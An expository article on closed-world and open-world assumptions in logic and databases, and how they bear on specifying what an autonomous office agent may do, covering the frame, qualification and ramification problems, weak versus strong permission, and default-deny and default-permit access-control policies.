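# Closed-world and open-world assumptions in specifying what an autonomous agent may do

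## What do the closed-world and open-world assumptions say?

The closed-world and open-world assumptions are two rules for reading a record that may have gaps. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that does not follow from the record counts as false. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the record neither proves nor refutes counts as unknown. Both names come from 1970s research on databases that answer questions by logical deduction. The same choice arises for an autonomous agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The agent's specification is the full set of rules, lists and definitions about what it may do, and no specification mentions every case.

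Suppose a specification allows an office agent to read, copy and move files between a company's internal stores and to email staff, and includes a list of those stores. A manager asks the agent to move the company archive to a new storage provider before the contract with the old one ends on Friday. The old provider's space is on the list, because somebody added it years ago when the archive moved there, but the new provider's is not. No rule forbids or allows sending files to an outside provider, because whoever wrote the rules never thought about outside providers. The agent's permission therefore depends on whether the new provider counts as an internal store, which the specification does not settle.

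### Who teaches whom

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out both assumptions in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), a technical report that appeared in a book the following year. His example was a school with four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and one database table.

| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| a | A |
| b | B |
| c | C |
| a | B |

Asked who does not teach B, a person reading the table would answer c and d. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", the same question returns no names, because an answer needs a proof and nothing in the table proves that c or d does not teach B. The rows showing that they do might just be missing.

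Proving c and d would require entering the negative facts too, such as that a does not teach C and b does not teach A. Four teachers and three students make twelve pairs, of which four are in the table, so the other eight would have to be added. That is manageable in this small example, but a school with 100 teachers and 1,000 students has 100,000 pairs, nearly all of them negative. Listing every negative fact is impractical for general knowledge, where *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes the set of true negative statements as "quasi-infinite". Databases therefore store the positive facts and rely on a convention for the negative ones.

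Reiter's convention works on ground atoms, which are statements that apply one predicate to named things, such as "c teaches B". Write DB for the database and P(t) for a ground atom. The closed-world assumption then adds to DB the set

{ ¬P(t) : DB does not prove P(t) }

and answers every question from the enlarged database. The test is proof, and a missing row is not enough. In Reiter's second example, a parts inventory, one rule makes every supplier of a part a supplier of its subparts. Acme supplies part p1, and widget w1 is a subpart of p1, so Acme supplies w1 even though no row pairs the two. A rule that negated every missing row would get this wrong.

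Nobody has to write out the added negations either. Reiter showed that a closed-world question breaks into simple positive look-ups combined by set operations, so that "who does not teach B" becomes all the teachers minus those who provably do. As long as the closed database is consistent, the positive look-ups have the same answers under both assumptions. For the office agent, both assumptions therefore give the same list of moves that the specification permits, and they differ only over moves that are not on it.

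The convention presupposes, in Reiter's words, "total knowledge about the domain". If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not leave the pair out of the table, because the omission would mean that a does not teach C. Reiter thought most applications met this condition and gave the example of an airline's flight database, where if no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, the flight does not connect them.

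That was a reasonable view of the databases of 1977, and it still holds for many. Razniewski and colleagues consider the closed-world assumption reasonable for corporate databases of employees and orders, and for student enrolment, since nobody becomes a student without signing up. The assumption does not suit most web-scale collections of facts. Their running example is a record of Marie Curie that gives Poland as the only citizenship. If the question is whether Curie was an Australian citizen, the closed reading gives "no", which happens to be right, and the open reading gives "unknown". But the record also lacks Curie's Russian and French citizenships, so the closed reading gives "no" for France too, which is wrong.

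### Where closing a database breaks it

Incomplete tables are a practical trouble. Reiter also found a logical one. Suppose the whole database is the single statement

Pa ∨ Pb

which means that a has the property P or b has it. The database does not prove Pa, so the closed-world assumption adds ¬Pa. It does not prove Pb, so the assumption adds ¬Pb. Now a lacks the property, b lacks it, and one of them has it. A consistent database has become inconsistent.

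The closed-world assumption can easily make a specification contradict itself. For example, someone might note that either the finance store or the legal store has clearance for personal data, and plan to look up which. The assumption then denies clearance to both stores, because neither clearance can be proved, and this contradicts the note. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a naive permission check that looked for a proof that an action is permitted would find one for any action.

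Reiter did not know of an exact description of the databases that survive closing, but could give a large class that does. A Horn clause is a clause with at most one positive part. In practice that covers plain facts, rules of the form "if this and this, then that", and flat exclusions such as "not both of these". It leaves out any rule or fact that concludes "this or that". Reiter's theorem is that a consistent database made up only of Horn clauses stays consistent when closed. The office agent's central rule qualifies:

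if x is an internal store and y is an internal store, then the agent may move files from x to y.

Another theorem in the report states that in a consistent Horn database under the closed-world assumption, purely negative clauses have no effect on any answer. Suppose the company adds a flat prohibition, "the agent may not move files to an outside provider". If no rule permitted such a move before, the closed-world assumption already made the permission false. The prohibition then changes nothing, except that it can expose a contradiction if somebody later enters a conflicting permission. Under the open-world assumption, the same prohibition changes the answer from unknown to "no". Razniewski and colleagues point out that a record holding only positive facts can never yield a "no" under this assumption, so every refusal has to follow from something written down.

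### Negation as failure

Applying Reiter's definition requires knowing that no proof exists. Apt and Bol (1994), in their survey *Logic Programming and Negation*, note that this is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can settle it for every program and every statement. The usual remedy is a rule that Clark (1978) proposed in *Negation as Failure*, at about the same time as Reiter's definition. The machine may infer "not P" if its search through every possible proof of P fails after finitely many steps. The programming language Prolog treats "not" this way.

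The two rules mostly agree, but they differ on circular definitions. Suppose a specification's only statement about trust is "a store is trusted if it is trusted". No proof of trust exists, so every store is untrusted under Reiter's assumption. Under Clark's rule nothing follows, because the search for a proof loops forever without failing.

Clark also explained what a programmer implicitly claims by using the rule. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, explains that each "if" becomes an "if and only if". For example, "a store is internal if it is the finance store, the legal store, or the old archive" becomes "a store is internal if and only if it is one of these". The closed-world assumption therefore adds a claim about the company that is not in the list and may be false.

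### Conclusions that new facts can remove

The assumptions also differ in how new information affects their conclusions. An inference relation is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. Classical logic is monotonic, and so is the open-world reading, which is classical logic applied to the record. Under this reading, a new fact can turn an "unknown" into a "yes" or a "no", but it cannot undo a "yes" or a "no" already given.

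The closed-world reading is non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Apt and Bol show this with a single rule, "p if q". If nothing else is on record, neither q nor p can be proved, so the closed-world reading gives "not p". Once q is added as a fact, "not p" no longer follows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), a travel agent looks for direct flights from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds no entry and tells the client that there are none. The travel agent tacitly assumes that the database is complete. A new row listing such a flight would overturn the answer, even though nothing the travel agent saw in the database was false.

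Apt and Bol separate two uses of such reasoning. The "static" use applies where the information is complete and the negative facts are left unwritten, as in a railway timetable. The "dynamic" use is drawing a conclusion from incomplete information and taking it back if more information contradicts it. In their example, a reasoner supposes that Tweety, a bird, can fly until it learns that Tweety is a penguin. The same program can serve both uses. If the IT department updates the list of internal stores on the day a contract is signed, the office agent's "not an internal store" is static and about as reliable as the timetable. If the list is two years old, the same conclusion is a guess, like the one about Tweety. The list itself doesn't show which case applies. A reasoner can withdraw a belief about Tweety without harm, but an agent that has acted on a guess may already have sent emails or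 moved files.

### Ontologies and the open world

In practice, the open-world assumption is used mainly with ontologies. An ontology is a set of categories and relations, with axioms that connect them. The standard language for writing ontologies on the web is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, whose semantics come from description logics, a family of formal logics mostly weaker than full first-order logic. In *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026) classify statements in three ways relative to a consistent ontology. A statement is entailed if it holds in every situation that satisfies the axioms, contradictory if it holds in none of them, and undetermined if it holds in some but not others. The closed-world assumption treats undetermined statements as false, just like contradictory ones. Mashkova and Hoehndorf object that new discoveries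 lie among the undetermined statements, and that a system that scores everything unrecorded as false cannot distinguish a plausible new finding from a logical impossibility.

The same axiom can act as a constraint under the closed-world assumption and as a rule for inferring new facts under the open-world assumption. One example is the axiom "whatever has a birth date is a person", applied to a record that gives an entry a birth date but doesn't state what kind of thing the entry is. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, read such axioms as constraints when checking the database queries that language-model agents write. On that closed-world reading, the entry violates the axiom. Under OWL's own semantics, which are open-world, there is no violation, and the axiom implies that the entry is a person. The entry is an error under both readings only if the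 record also classes it as a city and another axiom states that no city is a person, because the record then contradicts the axioms.

A checker can flag correct answers when it treats an ontology as closed but the publishers left it open. Orzechowski and colleagues measured this effect on UniProt, a large public database of proteins. The experts' own ontology, used as a checker, flagged more correct answers than a schema derived from the data did. On answers that agents had produced, its flags were only marginally more precise than flags placed at random. Published vocabularies are often incomplete. The paper cites a crawl of linked web data in which 14.3% of the statements used properties that none of the crawled vocabularies defined.

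### Is the new provider an internal store?

In the archive example, the manager's request names a new provider, and nothing about that provider can be proved from the specification. Under the closed-world assumption, "the new provider is an internal store" is therefore false. The rule about moving files then does not apply, so "the agent may move the archive to the new provider" is also false. Under the open-world assumption, both statements are unknown. The company may well regard rented storage as internal once it has signed the contract, as it evidently did with the old provider, or it may have listed the old provider by mistake.

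If the IT department adds the new provider to the list on Thursday, the rule applies and the move is permitted under either reading. The addition produces a new conclusion under the open reading, but under the closed reading it also means withdrawing two earlier ones. Before Thursday, neither truth value is enough to determine what the agent should do. "Unknown" leaves open whether it should go ahead, ask or refuse. "False" means only that no permission is on record, which stops the agent only if a further rule makes it refuse whatever lacks permission.

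Even if the company writes one reading into the instructions of an agent built on a language model, the agent may not follow it. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested this on cases much like the archive. In one, a service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but is blank on approval. The right answer to "may it deploy?" is "unknown" if the instructions declare an open world and "false" if they declare a closed one. The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each posed under both assumptions and under a mixed one that closes only the predicates declared complete. The right answer changes with the assumption in 192 of them. Six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta got all three versions of those 192 right between 18% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. Overall accuracy ranged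 from 71% to nearly 100%, but a program that ignored the instructions and always read gaps the same way would score 70%. Most of the models erred mainly by answering "unknown", even on matters that the instructions had declared complete. The scenarios come from templates, and the six models did not include the strongest of 2026, so the low scores may be weak evidence about the best current agents.

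A specification written in OWL can also have an effect its author did not intend. Suppose the author writes the limit as "whatever the agent moves files to is an internal store", intending it as a restriction, and the agent then moves the archive to a new provider and logs the move. A closed-world checker finds that the destination is not on the list of internal stores and flags a violation. An OWL reasoner infers from the same log entry that the new provider is an internal store. The author could block that inference by adding an axiom that no space owned by an outside company is an internal store. With the provider's ownership on record, the move would then contradict the specification under both readings. The list's entry for the old provider, which held the archive before the move, would also contradict it.

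## What must be complete for a list of permitted actions to work?

The closed-world assumption makes a specification complete about facts, but a list of permitted actions depends on more than facts. Suppose the office agent moves a budget file from the finance store to the legal store, as its central rule allows. The move will turn out as the list's author expected only if the specification is complete in five respects.

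| Complete about | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Facts | Whatever the record does not prove is false. |
| Objects | Nothing exists beyond the things named, and different names stand for different things. |
| Conditions | An action depends on nothing except its listed preconditions. |
| Effects | An action changes only what its description mentions. |
| Actions | No operation exists beyond those listed. |

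The assumptions about facts and objects come from database theory, and those about conditions, effects and actions come from AI research on describing actions in logic. Any one of the five can fail while the others hold.

One missing entry in a record of facts can be enough to permit an action that should be forbidden. Suppose an agent may move a file only if the file has no lock, and the company keeps a register of locks. A lawyer tells colleagues to treat a contract as locked but forgets to add the lock to the register. Under the closed-world assumption, the agent treats the contract as unlocked because the register shows no lock, and moves it.

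The same forgetfulness would have been harmless if the rule had required a release instead of the absence of a lock, because the agent would have found no release on record and left the contract alone. Whether the closed-world assumption makes an agent cautious therefore depends on the predicate it is applied to. A missing record permits the action if the rule checks for a lock, but forbids it if the rule checks for a release. The AI pioneer John McCarthy noted in *Circumscription* (1980) that the conclusions of a related rule of non-monotonic reasoning similarly depend on the predicates chosen to state the facts.

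### A store nobody named

Reiter's original assumption denies unproved statements about named things, and has no bearing on things without names. Reiter (1984), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*, therefore set out two further assumptions. The domain-closure assumption is that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. If their names are c₁ to cₙ, it reads

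∀x (x = c₁ ∨ x = c₂ ∨ … ∨ x = cₙ)

The unique-names assumption is that individuals with distinct names are distinct:

cᵢ ≠ cⱼ whenever i ≠ j

Three names need three such inequalities, and a hundred names need 4,950.

McCarthy gave an example of what a program cannot conclude without domain closure. Suppose the program treats a block as standing on block A only if the record puts it there. It can conclude that each known block is not on A, but not that there are no blocks on A. The office agent has the same problem if someone asks whether a copy of the payroll file exists outside the finance store. It can check every other store it has a name for, but to answer "no" it must also assume that there are no stores beyond those. If an employee once plugged a spare drive into the network and copied the payroll file to it, the answer is wrong, even though every entry about the named stores is right.

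The unique names assumption, that different names refer to different things, can fail on its own. For example, if the IT department renames the "legal" store to "contracts" but keeps the old name working, an agent that copies a file from "legal" to "contracts" as a backup will count two copies when there is only one.

Sometimes an author knows that two names may refer to the same thing. Reiter allowed for this with null values, which are placeholder names exempt from the unique-names assumption. *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models* gives an example in which an unidentified supplier provides a part and the database names two suppliers, Acme and Foo. The theory has three models, in which the unidentified supplier is Acme, Foo, or somebody else.

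The phrase "the new provider" in the manager's request is a placeholder of this kind until somebody names the company. The provider could be a firm whose space is already on the list of internal stores under another label. The closed-world conclusion that the new provider is not an internal store therefore needs the further premise that it is not one of the listed stores under a different name.

Giving the provider its own name makes the specification contradict itself. The domain-closure axiom implies that the provider is one of the things already named, while the unique-names assumption implies that it is none of them. Whenever a task brings in a new object, somebody must therefore add its name to the axiom before using the specification to decide what the agent may do.

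### Bridges and oars

McCarthy illustrated gaps in both objects and conditions with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone who hears the puzzle suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If bridges are ruled out, the person suggests a helicopter. Both suggestions are possible because the puzzle lacks domain closure. On hearing the intended solution, the same person points out a gap in the conditions by objecting that the boat might leak or have no oars.

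McCarthy called the difficulty of listing all the conditions for an action the qualification problem. Rowing across a river requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. A rule that tried to list every such requirement would be almost impossible to apply, and anyone could still think of one it missed.

McCarthy's remedy was to write a single general condition, that the action succeeds unless something prevents it. The program then conjectures that the only things preventing it are those that follow from the facts at hand. In his example of moving one block onto another, the possible obstacles are that one of the objects is not a block, that something is on top of one of them, or that the block to be moved is too heavy. If none of these applies, the program concludes that the move will work. This technique, called circumscription, makes the rules much shorter, but the conclusion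 is only as reliable as the list of obstacles someone thought to include. McCarthy accepted that the conclusion is safe within a puzzle, where by convention nothing unmentioned matters, but would be only a hypothesis for someone who met the six travellers at a real river.

McCarthy was concerned with whether an action succeeds, but permission to act can also depend on unlisted conditions. Suppose a court orders the company to leave certain contracts where they are. The legal department records the order correctly and on time, and the agent can read the record. But the rule for moving files mentions only locks, so the agent finds no lock and moves one of the contracts. Unlike the case of the forgotten lock, where the rule was right and a fact was missing, the failure here is in the rule, which doesn't check for court orders.

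In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith proposed replacing lists of conditions with general constraints on the domain. A program works out the result of an action while ignoring these constraints, then rules the action out if the result would violate one. The company could then state once that a contract under a court order must stay in its store, and this constraint would cover moving, renaming and any operation added later. Nobody would have to revisit each action's conditions, but somebody would still have to think of court orders in order to write the constraint.

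### What a move leaves alone

The situation calculus is the usual language for describing the effects of actions. A situation is the state of affairs after some sequence of actions, and do(a, σ) is the situation that results from action a in situation σ. A fluent is a property that can change from one situation to the next, such as whether a file is in a store. The simplest descriptions are effect axioms, such as "after the agent moves file f to store s, f is in s".

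If no effect axiom for an action mentions a fluent, nothing follows about that fluent after the action (Brachman and Levesque, 2003). For example, after the agent moves the budget file, the specification doesn't determine whether the payroll file is still in the finance store. A frame axiom could state that moving one file leaves other files where they are. But each action may need such an axiom for each fluent it doesn't change, so 20 kinds of action and 50 kinds of fluent could require up to 1,000 of them. The need for so many axioms is known as the frame problem. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) gives the example of an object's location, which stays the same when someone paints the object, the lights come on, it thunders or someone speaks.

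One response is a default named after STRIPS, an early planning program. Under this default, every action leaves every relation unchanged unless one can deduce otherwise. Reiter described it as in some sense the dual of the closed-world assumption, because it supplies a positive fact, such as "the payroll file is still there", when the negation cannot be proved.

Another response is to state which actions could have brought about a given change. Andrew Haas proposed this in 1987, and *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* gives an example: if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, its action was to put the object down. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, combined such statements with effect axioms in a single formula for each fluent, the successor-state axiom. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, gives its general form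 as

F(x, do(a, σ)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, σ) ∨ (F(x, σ) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, σ))

Here γ⁺ describes every way in which the fluent F can become true, and γ⁻ every way in which it can become false. For the fluent "file f is in store s", and an agent that can copy and move files, the axiom is

In(f, s, do(a, σ)) ↔ ∃r (a = copy(f, r, s) ∨ a = move(f, r, s)) ∨ (In(f, s, σ) ∧ ¬∃r (a = move(f, s, r)))

where copy(f, r, s) means copying f from store r to store s, and similarly for move. In words, f is in s after an action if and only if the action copied or moved f into s, or f was already in s and the action did not move it out.

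Suppose the agent moves the budget file from the finance store to legal. This action neither adds the payroll file to the finance store nor removes it, so the axiom implies that the payroll file stays there if it was there before. The same reasoning applies to emailing the staff, and neither case needs its own frame axiom. The reasoning requires unique names for actions, since otherwise "email the staff" might be another name for "move the payroll file".

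An axiom that uses "if and only if" assumes that its list of conditions is complete. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* notes that Reiter's method is for cases in which the known effect axioms cover every way a change can come about. In *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning*, De Giacomo and Levesque give an axiom that says an object is broken if and only if at least one of these conditions holds: it is fragile and someone has just dropped it, a bomb has just exploded near it, or it was already broken and nobody has just repaired it. Because the axiom doesn't list hammer blows, it implies that an intact vase stays intact when someone hits it with a hammer.

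Successor-state axioms remove the effort of writing down what an action leaves unchanged, but not the effort of computing it, a distinction Thielscher draws. If the agent moves 10,000 archive files one at a time, a proof that the payroll file hasn't moved has to carry that fact through all 10,000 steps. A variant of the axioms avoids this by updating the whole description of the world at once, but only if that description was complete to begin with.

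### A copy that sends an email

Even a correct axiom about where files are covers only that one fluent, and an action may indirectly change others. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives the example of somebody flipping a switch that turns off a light. Someone in the dark room then runs into a chair and gets hurt. The chair falls into a television set, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm. The ramification problem is how to reason about such indirect effects when the description of the action does not include them.

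Writing them all into the description is impractical. Thielscher considers a switch shared by n circuits, each of which also has its own switch and bulb. A complete description of flipping the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, one for each combination of switch positions. For ten circuits that is 2,048 laws, and adding one connection could mean rewriting all of them.

Thielscher instead describes only an action's direct effect and records causal links separately, such as "closing the first switch turns on the light, provided the second switch is closed". A program applies these links one after another until the state is consistent with the domain's constraints. The links need a direction because the constraint "the light is on if and only if both switches are closed" doesn't by itself rule out the absurd result that closing the first switch makes the second one spring open.

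In the office, the mail server might email every new file in the legal store to that store's subscribers, including an outside law firm. If the agent copies a salary file from the finance store to the legal store, the law firm receives it by email. The agent's facts are all correct, it has names for everyone involved, and the copy meets all its conditions, but the description of copying omits the email. If the specification's author had known how the mail server worked, a causal link would have included that effect ("a new file in the legal store causes an email to its subscribers").

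### Other people in the building

The last assumption is that no operation exists beyond those listed. Brachman and Levesque's (2005) lecture slides include "no hidden exogenous actions, no unnamed events" among the limitations of the situation calculus. Exogenous actions are those that come from outside the system. De Giacomo and Levesque give the example of a robot that opens a door. The robot can conclude that the door will stay open until it closes the door itself if nobody else is around, but not if the building has other occupants.

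For the office agent, the other occupant might be a clean-up script that deletes old files from the finance store at midnight. Suppose the agent sees an old tax return there in the afternoon and doesn't move it. The next morning, the agent concludes from the successor-state axiom that the file is still there and tells the manager so, although the script has deleted it.

The script runs and the automatic email goes out without the agent choosing either, and the line between an unlisted effect and an unlisted action is partly a convention. Thielscher suggests counting everything that happens until somebody has the chance to act again as a single step. By that test, the email is an effect of the copy because it goes out before anyone can stop it. The script is a separate action because it would have run whatever the agent did.

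An engineer can make the assumption true of the agent by giving it no operations except reading, copying, moving and emailing. But the successor-state axiom is correct only if the assumption also holds for everything else that can move or delete a file, and limiting the agent's operations doesn't restrict colleagues, scripts or the storage provider.

De Giacomo and Levesque weaken this requirement by attaching a guard, a condition that limits when an axiom applies. The axiom about the door holds only while the robot is alone in the building, and whenever the robot is in front of the door, it can sense whether the door is open. A robot that closes a door and later finds it open can infer that it is not alone. The office agent could trust its own records for a store that nobody else can change, and check any other store again before reporting on it.

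### Why closing the actions leaves the effects open

Writing a successor-state axiom requires a closed list of actions. Thielscher introduces the formula for all the ways a fluent can become true "on the assumption that a fixed, finite set of actions is considered relevant". However, a closed list of actions doesn't guarantee that the list of their effects is also closed.

The list of permitted actions determines which actions can replace a in do(a, σ), but the result also depends on σ, the situation in which the agent acts. Twenty yes-or-no properties allow more than a million different states, and the same copy command could have a different outcome in each. The causal links can also change while the list stays the same. If the IT department sets up the automatic emails on a Wednesday, copying a file to the legal store has an effect on Thursday that it did not have on Tuesday.

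An agent can therefore keep to its list and still do harm that nobody foresaw. The office agent may email only staff, and it never emailed the law firm. It copied a file between two internal stores, as the rule allows, and an auditor who compared its log with the list would find no violation.

The archive could go wrong in the same way even if the agent had full permission. Suppose the IT department adds the new provider to the list of internal stores on Thursday, and the agent moves every file before the contract ends on Friday. If the accounting system still looks for invoices at the old address, it stops paying suppliers on Monday. Each move was on the list and matched its description. Moving even one invoice would have stopped a payment, so this harm doesn't depend on whether a series of permitted steps can add up to something the author would have refused, which is a separate problem.

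The author could write rules about outcomes as well, such as "salary data stays inside the company" or "the accounting system can always find its invoices". To apply such a rule before acting, the agent has to predict what the action will cause. That prediction requires facts about the mail server and the accounting system that the description of the action left out. If the agent checks only afterwards, it can move the invoices back to their old address but can't take back the email.

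## If the specification is silent, should the agent act?

The office agent can do harm even if it takes only the actions on its permitted list. The list also leaves open what the agent should do about an action it omits, such as moving the archive to the new provider. Under the closed-world assumption, the agent has no permission for the move, but it takes a further rule to require the agent to refuse.

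### Two meanings of "permitted"

An act has weak permission if no rule forbids it, and strong permission if some rule expressly permits it. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew this distinction in the 1960s, and the legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin developed it in *Normative Systems* (1971). The office agent has strong permission to move a budget file from the finance store to the legal store, because its central rule expressly permits that move. It has at most weak permission to upload the archive to the new provider, because no rule permits or forbids using outside providers.

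Von Wright separated the two because nobody can list every possible act. New kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change, so every authority leaves some acts without a rule. A company that wrote its rules before online storage rental existed could not have considered it.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, writes Op for "p is obligatory". Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, use one permission operator for each meaning. Weak permission is defined through obligation:

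P_w p = ¬O¬p

In words, p is weakly permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from p. Strong permission, P_s, has no such definition, because it requires a norm that permits p. An axiom rules out an act that is both forbidden and strongly permitted:

¬(O¬p ∧ P_s p)

If an action p is strongly permitted (P_s p), it is not forbidden (O¬p does not hold), so it is also weakly permitted. Weak permission does not imply strong permission, since the specification may lack O¬p only because nobody considered p.

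Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, show why it matters to distinguish strong from weak permission. In their invented town, the rules forbid dogs and let residents have a cat or not, but don't mention bobcats. John wants to keep a bobcat in his garden. He thinks he is allowed to, but the mayor thinks he should have asked. In the model, the town is indifferent about cats, so it ranks a house with a cat and the same house without one equally. It has no ranking for bobcats, so a house with a bobcat and the same house without one are incomparable. An agent with strong permission, like that for cats, knows that its principals accept either outcome, while an agent with only weak permission, like that for bobcats, doesn't know what they would accept. *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* gives an everyday example of this difference,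 in which a child whom nobody has forbidden to smoke cannot plausibly claim to have permission.

Weak permission can also come from conflicting rules. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule is ranked above the other, the paper's logic derives neither the prohibition nor the obligation, so both entering and staying out are weakly permitted. An agent that acted whenever it had weak permission could not distinguish this unresolved conflict from a case in which it was free to choose.

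Some logics handle conflicts between norms less cautiously. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, argue that a sceptical approach discards viable obligations too early. Their logic accepts a conclusion if it follows from at least one consistent way of applying the norms. In the park example, the driver would be obliged to enter under one way of applying the rules and to stay out under another, and would still have to choose between them.

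### Is everything permitted that no rule forbids?

Alchourrón and Bulygin objected that the principle "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" is either empty or possibly false. If "permitted" means only "not forbidden" (weak permission), the principle is true of any set of rules and decides nothing. If it means "expressly permitted by a rule" (strong permission), the principle is false of the office agent's specification unless somebody adds a rule that expressly permits every act the other rules don't forbid.

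The legal philosopher Joseph Raz took the other side. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, reconstructs the argument. Write LRp for "the law gives a conclusive reason to do p". Raz treats omitting p as permitted exactly when no such reason exists:

¬LRp ↔ LPerm¬p

The law either gives a conclusive reason for an act or it does not, so every act has a legal status and silence alone cannot create a gap in the law. Raz called closure rules of this kind "analytic truths rather than positive legal rules". If one person claims a service from another and no law grants a right to it, then on Raz's view the claimant has no right and the court should decide for the other party.

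Navarro objects that Raz's rule is a tautology once "permitted" means "not forbidden", and a tautology cannot decide a case. Navarro also argues that if judges do have a duty to dismiss claims that no law supports, the duty must come from a social source, such as an authority's decision, and not from the meaning of a word. Navarro quotes von Wright himself, who later answered "Certainly not by means of logic" to the question of whether a legal order can be secured against gaps and contradictions.

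For an agent, the second objection seems decisive. An engineer may define "permitted" however is convenient, but the program still needs an instruction that connects the word to what the agent does. If the agent goes ahead with every weakly permitted act, somebody built in that rule and could have built in the opposite one. Raz's view would not settle the archive case either, because he accepted that the law leaves gaps where its terms are vague or its reasons conflict, and "internal store" is vague about rented space.

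Von Wright noticed that the opposite closing rule, "whatever is not permitted is forbidden", can be impossible to follow. Suppose no rule permits the agent to upload the archive or to leave it where it is. If the closing rule covers both doing and refraining, it forbids both, and the agent cannot comply. The specification's author can avoid this by limiting the rule to doing. In computing, this limited rule is usually called default deny. Under it, refraining never needs permission, which is harmless only as long as refraining does no damage.

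### A collision at sea and a union of states

International law and the law of the European Union have adopted opposite defaults. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice decided for Turkey in 1927, on the president's deciding vote after the judges split evenly. Its judgment applied default permit to states, holding that restrictions on their independence "cannot therefore be presumed".

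The 1958 Convention on the High Seas later allowed only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own state to bring criminal proceedings over such collisions. The change came three decades too late to help the officer, whom a Turkish court had already convicted. Under default permit, people normally add a missing prohibition after seeing what happens without it.

Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act only within the competences that its member states have conferred on it in the treaties. This is default deny, because the Union has no power over a matter unless the treaties grant it. The member states keep every competence they have not conferred, so they can still deal with matters that the Union cannot.

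An agent resembles the Union more than it resembles a sovereign state, because somebody else grants all its powers. The comparison gives some support to default deny, but it concerns the source of authority and does not bear directly on safety. It also shows that the harm done by a refusal depends on whether someone else can act instead. A member state can still act when the Union lacks a power, and the IT department can still do the upload by hand when the office agent refuses it, provided that somebody there knows about the refusal before Friday.

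### Closed, open and mixed policies

Access control is the part of computer security that decides whether to grant a request to read, change or run something. In *Access Control*, Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati define the two classical defaults. A closed policy denies an access unless there is a positive authorization for it, and an open policy allows an access unless there is a negative authorization for it. Most systems use closed policies, and open policies have usually been limited to settings that need little protection.

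Both policies can operate side by side. Jajodia, Samarati and Subrahmanian, in *A Logical Language for Expressing Authorizations* (1997), write them as rules of a logic program:

do(file1, s, +a) ← dercando(file1, s, +a)

do(file2, s, +a) ← ¬dercando(file2, s, −a)

Here *dercando* stands for an authorization the system has derived from its rules, with + for permission and − for denial, and *do* stands for the authorization the system will treat as valid. The first line applies a closed policy to file1, so a subject s may perform action a on it if the system can derive a permission. The second line applies an open policy to file2, so s may perform a on it if the system cannot derive a denial. The "¬" works like Prolog's "not", so failing to derive an authorization settles the outcome in both lines, whether that authorization is a permission (file1) or a denial (file2).

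A mixed policy uses both permissions and denials, usually to handle exceptions. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati imagine a group of a thousand users in which everyone except Bob should have access. A closed policy needs 999 separate permissions, while a mixed policy needs only one permission for the group and one denial for Bob.

The drawback is that two authorizations can now conflict, as they already do in Bob's case. Jajodia and colleagues distinguish four ways of resolving such conflicts. To see how they differ, suppose that the office agent may move files to any internal store, that the list of internal stores still includes the old provider's space, and that a newer rule forbids moving payroll files to any outside company. The agent is then both permitted and forbidden to move a payroll file to the old provider.

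| Conflict rule | What happens to the payroll file |
|---|---|
| No conflict allowed | The system reports an error in the specification. |
| Denials take precedence | The agent may not move the file. |
| Permissions take precedence | The agent may move the file. |
| Nothing takes precedence | The two rules cancel out, and the default decides. |

With the last of these, two contradictory rules have the same effect as no rule, much like the two rules about the park. Other systems follow the more specific rule, the more recent one, or the one whose author has more authority. Following the more specific rule works well in Bob's case, but fails if an organization wants to keep every consultant out of private projects, because a permission for one named consultant would override the ban. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati conclude that no such method of resolving conflicts fits every situation.

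Requests that no authorization mentions need a rule of their own. Requiring an explicit authorization for every possible request would be too much work to administer, so systems use an open or closed default. In one program that Jajodia and colleagues give, the default is a single line:

grant(o, u, R, −a) ← ¬grant(o, u, R, +a)

If the system cannot derive that user u, acting in roles R, may perform action a on object o, a further rule requires it to deny the request.

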